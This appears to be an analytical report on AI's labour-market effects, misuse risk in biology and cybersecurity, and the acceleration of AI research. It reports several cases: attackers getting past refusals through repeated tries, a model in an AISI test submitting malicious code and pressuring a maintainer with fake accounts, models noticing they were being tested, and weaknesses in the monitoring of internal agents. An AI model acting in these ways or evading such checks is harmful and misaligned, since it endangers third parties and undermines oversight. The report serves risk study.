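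Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment at the firms they studied rose by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 4%. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. The researchers report a 19% gap because, if each group had started with 100 workers, the exposed group would now have 89, which is 19% fewer than the other group's 110.

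Nearly half of the 19% gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so it does not mean that employment fell by 19%. Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. Employers hired fewer young workers for exposed jobs, but those already in such jobs did not become more likely to leave or be dismissed. The gap has widened from 15% in July 2025, and it is concentrated in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to Claude. Base pay has hardly changed.

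### Could something else explain the gap?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether other changes could explain the result. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic, and remote work may have made employers less willing to train beginners. Leaving out computer occupations barely changed the result, and leaving out technology firms made it only slightly smaller. They also compared the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI, adjusting for other differences between them.

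| Adjusted for | Employment growth of 22- to 25-year-olds, most exposed fifth compared with least exposed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 percentage points lower |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points lower |
| Remote work | 15.2 points lower |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 points lower |
| All three | 8.0 points lower |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, and remote work explains only a little. Adjusting for education halves it, and with all three adjustments the remainder could be due to chance. But it's unclear whether adjusting for education is right. Language models are good at textbook knowledge, so AI might be hurting young graduates in particular, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect. If graduates are struggling for another reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the adjustment is correct. Among occupations in which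 fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, young people's employment still fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed, which is evidence against education being the whole explanation.

The timing is also ambiguous. Exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic, and by mid-2020 young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations had gained about 13 points on those in the least exposed fifth. They have since lost about 30 points, of which about 13 reverse the pandemic gain and about 17 remain unexplained. The decline began before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which suggests that AI didn't start it. But exposed occupations were back to roughly their pre-pandemic position by then, and a simple return to normal should have stopped there.

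The biggest doubt about the result is whether it holds nationwide. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers from 2022 to 2024 was 2.2 percentage points, with a margin of error that included zero. In the ADP data, which overrepresent large firms and exposed occupations, the gap was 13.2 points over the same period. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, trace the discrepancy mainly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey. They regard their results as early warning signs, not as an estimate of what AI has caused.

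### Other records, other answers

The Budget Lab at Yale found little relationship between AI exposure and total employment in another national survey, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026). This is consistent with the payroll study, which also found little effect on workers as a whole. People aged 22 to 25 made up about 7% of the payroll sample, and a little over half of them were in the more exposed occupations. Even if AI caused the whole gap, it would have reduced total employment by less than 1%, which is easy to miss in a survey of all ages.

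French records show a similar pattern in hiring. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report in *Generative AI*, a Banque de France article of October 2026, that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the drop at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Fewer people are also leaving their jobs, so this drop doesn't mean there are 75,000 fewer jobs each year. Total employment does not differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

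Studies of US hiring disagree about whether AI caused the decline in junior hiring. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab, Lambert and Schindler found that junior workers make up a falling share of new hires in jobs exposed to AI, but that remote work can explain this. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method to the payroll data and found that AI exposure still predicted the decline after accounting for remote work. They suspect the results differ because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job postings. Johnston and Makridis, using US data up to 2024, found that greater exposure to AI was associated with rising employment in a sector.

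### Why jobs can disappear before AI matches the workers

Suppose AI makes a call centre's staff 15% more productive, in line with the studies Stanford HAI cites, and the number of calls stays the same. The centre then needs about 13% fewer people (1 − 1/1.15), even if the AI can't handle a difficult call without help. An employer might also stop hiring because it expects AI to improve. A third of the organisations in Stanford HAI's report expected AI to reduce their workforce within a year.

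Stable employment is equally weak evidence that AI performs worse than the workers. Employment can hold steady because a company doesn't use AI, because the law requires a person to take responsibility, or because demand grows as fast as productivity. Radiologists, for example, remain in short supply even though AI outperforms them on some image-reading tasks.

The fall in employment also doesn't show whether AI matches experts, because it occurred among 22- to 25-year-olds, most of whom are new to their occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment among experienced workers grew faster in occupations that rely more on tacit knowledge, even after adjusting for education. This pattern fits the idea that AI can replace what beginners learned in college more easily than what experienced workers learned on the job. But the study doesn't test anyone's work, so it can't confirm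 that explanation.

Comparing companies that use AI with companies that don't should come closer to isolating its effect, but the results so far conflict. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab describes a US study by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger in which junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI, while senior employment hardly changed. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found the same decline among young workers, but it was unrelated to whether their employer encouraged them to use AI. Companies that adopt AI early may also differ from others in ways that affect hiring. Payroll records don't show the quality of the work either, so a company that hired fewer analysts and got worse reports from AI would look the same as one that hired fewer and got better reports.

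## Misuse: whether attackers need expert-level AI

An AI system too unreliable to replace an accountant could still help an attacker do enormous damage. The attacker may need only one success, while an employer has to deal with the system's failures.

### The argument from scarce expertise

The usual argument about misuse is that few people have the expertise needed to cause mass harm. AI can supply that expertise, so more people will be able to cause such harm, and some of them may want to.

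This argument only requires AI to supply the expertise a particular attacker lacks, not to match an expert at everything. A trained biologist would need less help than a history graduate. But the argument assumes that a lack of expertise is what stops people now. If they can't get the materials, or don't want to hurt anyone, better advice will make little difference.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a second danger in cybersecurity, that AI could increase the damage an attack does. This could happen even if no novice became a hacker. A skilled hacker could benefit from a less skilled system if it did the routine work cheaply enough for them to attack a thousand companies instead of ten.

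### OpenAI's danger levels

AI companies decide in advance which abilities would call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concentrates on "severe harm", which means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage that runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. It sets two danger levels, High and Critical. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model at the High level, and while it is still developing a model at the Critical level.

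| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Gives novices meaningful help to create known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without people, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal |

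The biology levels depend mainly on whom the model helps. OpenAI counts anyone with "a basic relevant technical background" as a novice, so its novices know more than the English and film graduates in Zhang and colleagues' study. The cybersecurity levels depend on what the model can do and how well defended its targets are, and don't mention novices or experts. Neither definition of High requires a model to match an expert.

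The definitions leave a lot to judgement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 document, points out that the High level for biology could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. If a million people have the necessary background, that could mean a hundred new potential attackers or a million. The definitions may also change soon, as *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework.

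OpenAI's ratings have risen faster in cybersecurity than in biology. In 2025 OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology as a precaution, though it acknowledged having no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. It first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. That September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. Like GPT-6 Astra, its successors GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol are rated Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

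### Some help with every step

An attack usually involves several steps, and failing at any one of them stops it. Suppose there are five steps, and a novice has an independent 60% chance of completing each.

| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing all five |
|---|---|
| 60% for every step | 8% |
| 95% for one step, 60% for the other four | 12% |
| 80% for every step | 33% |
| 95% for every step | 77% |

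A system that gives moderate help with every step can be more dangerous than one that gives expert-level help with a single step. Expert-level help with one step raises the novice's overall chance of success from 8% to 12%, and perfect help would raise it only to 13%. Moderate help with all five steps raises it to 33%. That is less than half the chance of an expert who completes each step 95% of the time, but four times the novice's chance alone.

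The same calculation shows why a single difficult step can be an effective barrier. If a novice has a 2% chance of completing one of the steps, help with the other four cannot raise the overall chance above 2%. OpenAI said it rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High and not Critical in cybersecurity because the model could find flaws and produce parts of an attack, but had not completed a full attack without human help.

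### One success in ten tries

Attackers can also try more than once. A system that succeeds 30% of the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries (1 − 0.7¹⁰). That can be enough for a criminal who needs to break into one company out of ten. But the system's chance of succeeding all ten times is only about 6 in a million (0.3¹⁰), so it can be useless to an employer who needs ten sets of accounts to be right.

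This advantage shrinks when failed attempts take a long time or attract attention. If each attempt takes two months, ten attempts take 20 months. If each failure has a 50% chance of getting the attacker caught, the chance of succeeding before being caught is at most 46%, however many attempts they plan.

Attackers also have to recognise which versions work. If each version has a 30% chance of working, someone who makes ten but can't test any of them and can use only one still has a 30% chance of picking one that works.

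Repeated attempts are rarely independent. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without seeing its source code. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in a single attempt and 68.7% within four attempts. If every attempt at every task had the same independent chance of success, the model would have solved 96% within four attempts. It evidently kept failing at the same tasks, so trying again helped much less than that.

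### Biology, where retries are slow

In Active Site's laboratory trial, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues let participants attempt each task as often as they liked for eight weeks, yet only about 5% of those with AI completed the core tasks. Retrying laboratory work is slow because cells take days to grow and a failure may not be visible until long after the mistake that caused it. A novice also may not be able to tell what went wrong.

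OpenAI's biology rating relies heavily on written tests, which don't measure any of this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the model with biologists on four of them. On three, the threshold is a score that about a fifth of the biologists reached. On the fourth, which tests tacit knowledge, the threshold is the score someone would get by giving the biologists' most common answer to each question.

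| Test | Expert threshold | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Correcting well-known published procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Correcting unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct so that it doesn't mistake them for a lack of knowledge. This matters most on the 60-question tacit knowledge test, where the scores imply that Astra got 38 questions right and declined to fully answer 16. It was right on 86% of the other 44. That rate would still put it above the threshold on the full test if the questions it declined were no harder than the rest.

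Astra passed three of the four thresholds, and OpenAI rated it High as a precaution. OpenAI added that further laboratory trials might change its conclusion. That caution is reasonable, because the models in Active Site's trial had also done well on written biology tests.

For the Critical level, OpenAI asked Astra to predict the results of unpublished experiments. Astra fell short of the threshold on all four tests. However, OpenAI set these thresholds by judgement, drawing partly on a survey of outside experts. It didn't report how well specialists would do on the same tests, so we can't tell from the scores how close Astra is to an expert in biological design.

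SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found no "distinct step change in biological capabilities" in the newest model compared with earlier ones.

Automated laboratories could eventually make it cheaper to retry failed experiments. Turner describes a test in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to plan changes to the DNA of three harmless organisms and check the results. But the laboratory was simulated, so the test left out the ways real cells and equipment fail. In biology, the difficulty of the physical work remains the best reason to doubt that a model with expert knowledge gives novices expert abilities.

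### Cybersecurity, where a computer can check the result

In cybersecurity, an attacker can often tell within seconds whether an attempt worked, and can practise unnoticed on a private copy of the target. Unreliable AI is therefore much more useful for cyberattacks than for laboratory work.

OpenAI's strongest evidence for the Critical rating comes from tests on a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. OpenAI's security specialists gave Astra the goal, the software's source code and standard research tools. They supervised the work for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas or direction. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both programs and turned them into working attacks, taking less than 12 hours for the operating system.

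The browser test took longer, and specialists helped in a small but useful way. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack, but the specialists found that it had been testing on a version without some of the normal protections. They told it to try the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. A novice might not have noticed the missing protections, but they would have seen the attack fail as soon as they tried it on an ordinary copy of the browser, and could then have told the model to keep working.

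The security company Irregular tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, meaning one with the strongest protections, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", so the rating involves some extrapolation from the browser and operating system. The rating still seems sensible, since a model can do great damage without defeating the best-protected systems.

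Irregular also ran ten longer attack scenarios, and the results illustrate the difference between an attacker's needs and an employer's. Astra completed nine of the ten at least once, but its average success rate was 59%. Irregular estimated that each success across its tests cost about a third as much with Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol, so an attacker with a fixed budget could afford many more tries.

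OpenAI reports no human baseline for any of these tests, so the results can't show what share of security specialists Astra would beat. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known browser flaws into working attacks, but it had probably seen some of the flaws in its training data. In one case, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and succeeded by using another it recalled. On flaws disclosed after its training data ended, Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 5.5%, which is better evidence of progress than the perfect score.

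In July, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test inadvertently hacked a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Astra was not involved. A criminal would still have to get past the developer's safeguards to direct a model at a chosen victim, but the incident shows that success in tests can carry over to real organisations' systems.

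Government agencies and AI companies expect such attacks to become more common. In June, the intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI-powered attacks on advanced systems could be months away, not years, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies published a similar warning in an open letter. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that they expect hospitals and water treatment plants to be among the targets, because AI makes sophisticated attacks cheaper and available to more people. The companies know what their models can do, but some also sell security products, so they have a financial interest in the warning.

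### Weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography protects private messages, payments and software updates, so a weakness in a common method could affect a large part of the internet at once. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that the company's researchers had used Claude Mythos Preview to find two new attacks, neither of which affected any system in use. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other worked against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind.

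The findings announced in December are more serious. In a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies don't name the affected methods or explain how the attacks work. They write that the public faces no immediate threat, and that the weaknesses don't affect the newer standards that the US government chose to resist quantum computers.

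US agencies had referred to the same discoveries three days earlier, in two notices that seemed to differ about the danger. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. In a joint statement, that agency and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. Both notices could be right if the attacks are impractical for now, or if only a few organisations could carry them out.

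These discoveries don't fit the argument from scarce expertise very well. The danger in that argument is that AI will give many people abilities that some experts already have. Here, AI helped find weaknesses that experts had apparently missed, and the people using it were researchers at two leading AI companies. The joint statement doesn't explain how much those researchers contributed, so it isn't evidence that a novice could have done the same. But once someone has found an attack and written it down, using it may take much less skill than finding it. The companies have restricted access to their findings and tightened security around their most capable models.

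### Materials, intent and detection

Sceptics argue that expertise is only one of several barriers to mass harm, and that AI does little to remove the others. In biology, an attacker also needs equipment and materials, some of which suppliers control. If a novice has little chance of getting them, expert help with the other steps won't achieve much. This is a strong reason to keep those controls tight. The sceptics' argument is weaker in cybersecurity, where an attacker may need only a computer and access to a model.

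Giving more people the skills for an attack can raise the risk even if hardly anyone wants to kill thousands of people. Suppose 10,000 people have the skills and one person in a million wants to carry out the attack. The expected number of people with both the skills and the intent is 0.01. If AI raises that 10,000 to a million, the expected number rises to 1. This assumes that intent is as common among the newly capable as among today's experts, but it could be rarer or more common. Lack of intent is also less of a barrier in cybersecurity, because many more people want to steal money than want to start an epidemic.

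Attackers also risk being caught, sometimes by the AI company whose model they use. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of test requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cybersecurity help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Retries help attackers here too. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, at least one of ten would succeed 59% of the time (1 − 0.915¹⁰). The real chance should be lower, because other software screens the conversations and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

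Such safeguards can also fail in ways their developer has missed. SecureBio found that an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra, tested with an outer layer of protection switched off, rarely refused to help get around checks on DNA orders. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every such request, as the variants with full protection had done throughout. These safeguards also don't cover other developers' models, and the joint statement on cryptography points out that American companies are not the only ones doing this research.

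### Defenders have the same tools

The sceptics' best argument in cybersecurity is that defenders can use AI too, often first. After its tests on the browser and operating system, OpenAI had Astra write reports and fixes, and sent the findings to the software's maintainers. It also gave selected testers earlier access to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities. The companies' August letter also said that AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses.

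Finding a flaw first helps defenders only if people install the fix in time. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use a program with a serious flaw and 99% of them install the update. An attacker who can check them all with little effort will still find the ten that are vulnerable. Like an employer who needs every piece of work to be right, defenders have to secure every hospital, because an attacker needs only one success. Safeguards on AI systems can also hinder defenders. At launch, Astra refused some advanced tasks that security teams use to confirm that a flaw is real, though OpenAI planned to relax this for approved users.

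Replacing cryptography takes longer than updating a program. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected moving their own systems to the newer cryptographic standards to take several more years. They now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, and to move their most critical systems sooner.

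## Loss of control: whether AI can replace AI researchers

Misuse requires a person who wants to do harm. Another worry is that developers could lose control of AI systems that act against their wishes. The argument for this concern usually starts with AI's effect on AI research.

### The premise that needs experts

AI systems are taking over more of the work of improving AI. Better systems do that work faster, which produces still better systems sooner. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. If it goes far enough, people will no longer have time to test and understand each system before it helps build the next. If one of those systems has goals its developers didn't intend, they may not find out until it is too capable for them to correct.

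*When AI Builds AI*, a report by Newman, Khan and colleagues on a July 2025 expert workshop, describes this view alongside a more relaxed one, in which AI is an ordinary extension of the software researchers already use.

In the argument about loss of control, only the premise that AI can replace human researchers requires expert-level ability. As long as people choose the goals and interpret the results, they limit the speed of the research and have some chance of noticing a problem. Comparisons with experts can neither support nor refute the claim about unintended goals, because that claim doesn't depend on expertise.

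So far AI can do only part of an AI researcher's job. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but is much weaker at choosing goals. The best model on *TasteVal*, where feedback was quick, beat experts at designing experiments. But OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks without help.

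### Why the last few tasks matter so much

Suppose AI makes a share *f* of the work *s* times as fast and doesn't affect the rest. If the work used to take one year, the unaffected part still takes 1 − *f* years and the accelerated part takes *f*/*s* years. The overall speed-up is therefore:

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Computer scientists know this formula as Amdahl's law.

| Share of the work accelerated | Overall speed-up if that share goes 10 times as fast | Overall speed-up if that share takes no time |
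|---|---|---|
| Half | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| Nine tenths | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |
| All of it | 10 times | No limit |

An AI system that did half of all AI research instantly would only double the pace. One that did 90% instantly would make research ten times as fast, and the remaining 10% would then take up all the time. Getting better at the tasks it already did would add no more speed, but doing 99% of the work instantly would make research 100 times as fast. The speed-up therefore depends most on how well AI does the tasks it is worst at, so an average score across research tasks is a poor guide to how close AI is to runaway progress.

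The formula assumes that research needs its tasks in fixed proportions, but real researchers are more flexible. Kwa, a researcher at METR, considered what an eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output implies about its research. If staff had spent half their time on code, and every piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work, faster coding could at most have doubled code output. The eightfold rise suggests that staff now write code they wouldn't have bothered with before, such as quick tests of less promising ideas, so it doesn't show that research progress also rose eightfold.

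AI could also change which tasks research requires. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) splits the work of a leading AI company into more than 60 tasks and rates how far AI automates each. It notes that AI systems might not need some of these tasks, such as writing a memo to summarise results, if they can share information in other ways. They might also make progress in ways that don't resemble human research, which a list of human tasks would miss.

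Another reply to the bottleneck argument is that the bottleneck may not last. Suppose AI can't do the last tenth of the work, and developers would need five years at the old pace to build a system that could. If research is already going ten times as fast, they will need six months. The formula gives the speed-up at one moment, but the speed-up itself can quickly raise the share *f*.

Limits on computing power may be harder to overcome. Testing an idea often means training a model, which takes time on expensive chips. Better researchers can get more from the same chips by choosing their experiments well, but they still need to run experiments.

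### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best outside evidence on how much AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They also saw Anthropic's forecasts for a future model, according to METR's summary (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). But they didn't have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

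METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

| Analysis of the index | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
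|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

The 1.4 could mean that the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, which would make the recent rise look too steep, or that other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The result also depends a good deal on unreleased models. Mowshowitz observes that, based only on Anthropic's public models, someone could argue for a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace.

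METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, that is about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power isn't the cause, but it thinks factors other than AI contributed to the early acceleration in late 2025. Progress can also speed up because people find a better method. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

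Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material could help other developers move faster. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks among the redactions. This is unfortunate because, under the formula, bottlenecks are the most important thing to know about. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but the public can't verify that finding.

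METR has some incentive to please the companies it studies, since it needs their permission to study them. It acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access. It also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR took no payment. On balance, its conclusion deserves considerable weight, though less than it would if the evidence were published.

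AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. That report leaves out the restriction to well-specified tasks, and METR considers the link to broader real-world ability uncertain. METR also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". If METR is right about the cause of the speedup, AI has greatly accelerated research without replacing the researchers.

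### How much faster the researchers must be

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted version.

Her calculation splits progress into two sources, better software and more computing power. If each contributed one unit in the past, doubling the total would mean going from two units to four. With computing power still contributing one, software would have to contribute three, so it would have to improve three times as fast. Under her assumptions, software contributed somewhat more than half, so she estimates that it would have to improve two to three times as fast.

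Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so that progress is proportional to the square root of their product. With the same computing power, doubling the speed of progress takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. She rounds the nine up to perhaps ten because researchers make the easiest improvements first. This is close to the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report.

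The result matches the staff's own estimates, but this is weak support because programmers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that software progress grows with the square root of labour. If labour mattered more than experiments, with an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, tripling software progress would take about 4.8 times as much labour instead of nine times.

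A tenfold speed-up would also be surprising because, under the formula for overall speed-up, AI would have to greatly accelerate at least nine tenths of the researchers' work. That would include most of the planning and interpretation at which Anthropic considers Claude weak. Either AI helps more with judgement than it appears to, researchers have reorganised their work around what AI does well, or the labour speed-up is less than tenfold.

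### Danger levels for AI research

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Cotra explains that the company meets it when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause. The threshold doesn't require AI to match any particular researcher.

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. Anthropic was less certain in a private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), giving a central estimate just below two and describing a speed-up above two as plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR (2026) agreed that the catastrophic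 risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold.

Early in November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In its amended securities filing of 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows this because it counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one. But the filing doesn't provide a second measurement to confirm METR's finding that AI has already roughly doubled the pace. Cotra thinks the company had also met the threshold on observed progress.

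OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework rates a model High in "AI self-improvement" if it helps each researcher as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer would. A Critical rating requires fully automated research, shown by either a superhuman AI research scientist or a sustained fivefold acceleration of progress. Only the Critical rating depends on AI replacing experts. OpenAI has rated GPT-6.2 Astra High.

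### Two forecasts from the same week

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project, known for its *AI 2027* scenario, moved its forecasts earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all say that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Before this update, the member who expected it soonest gave a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029.

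They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They reached the 2027 date for the AI researcher by several methods.

| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent trend in research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's record of how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff's reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
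| The project's full model, adjusted to fit METR's estimate | February 2027 |

These methods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. They rely mostly on METR's report and on Anthropic's data about itself, so an error in either would shift several of the dates together. The project's full model had given less than a 4% chance to an AI-driven speed-up of at least 1.7 by November. That is a reason both to revise the model and to suspect that METR's estimate is somewhat high. If the overall acceleration were 1.3, which METR wouldn't find surprising, and AI's share of it were still 80%, the AI-driven speed-up would be only 1.24. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and they call their analysis of why the model was wrong highly preliminary.

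On the same day, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) set out a different view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They take recursive self-improvement seriously and expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. Most tests of whether AI can do AI research use tasks with verifiable answers. When Kapoor and colleagues had leading agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

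They also argue that the pace of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. Drugs discovered faster with AI must still go through clinical trials, for example. They don't treat such limits as fixed, and want to know whether institutions can make drug testing faster and more efficient. They favour many defences against AI's dangers, and "alignment", the effort to give AI the goals its developers intend, is only one of them. They consider society's resilience the most neglected.

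METR's report can't settle the disagreement about open-ended research, because its published figures come from well-specified tasks. The rejected papers are more direct evidence, but they only show what particular agents could do at one time, and reviewers reject plenty of papers by human researchers too. Repeating that experiment with each new generation of models, and comparing the results with papers by people working to the same deadline, would be more informative than extrapolating benchmark scores again.

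The argument that society's pace limits AI's effects is much stronger for economic effects than for loss of control. Hospitals and regulators can slow the arrival of a new drug, but an AI company can use a new model in its own research on the day it finishes training. Outside institutions would still affect how much harm an uncontrolled system could do, so resilience matters even if Lifland and colleagues are right about the dates.

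### Risks that don't wait for expert-level AI

An AI agent with only moderate ability can do damage if people give it enough access. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, with internet access on and cybersecurity safeguards off, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute's investigations have found no evidence of real-world harm, according to Bot Mutiny. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that newer Claude models attacked less often but more often said they were being tested.

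Widespread use makes even rare failures a problem. If a company runs 100,000 agent sessions a day and one in 50,000 goes badly wrong, it will have two serious failures a day, whether or not its agents match its best engineers. It therefore needs reliable monitoring. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found weaknesses in the system OpenAI used until July to monitor its internal agents. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected the system in use, though METR hasn't verified this.

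Faster progress also shortens the time for safety work well before AI replaces any researchers. If an advance that used to take six months now takes three, testers have half as long to study one model before the next arrives. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. AI can speed up safety research too, so the balance between safety work and making models more capable matters. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between the two, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment midway, before METR had reached a conclusion.

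### When experts can no longer judge the work

Experts can catch the mistakes of AI that falls short of them, but they may not be able to tell good work from bad once it surpasses them. SecureBio already has this problem with a few questions on its virology test. METR also notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, so they provide less information about the strongest models.

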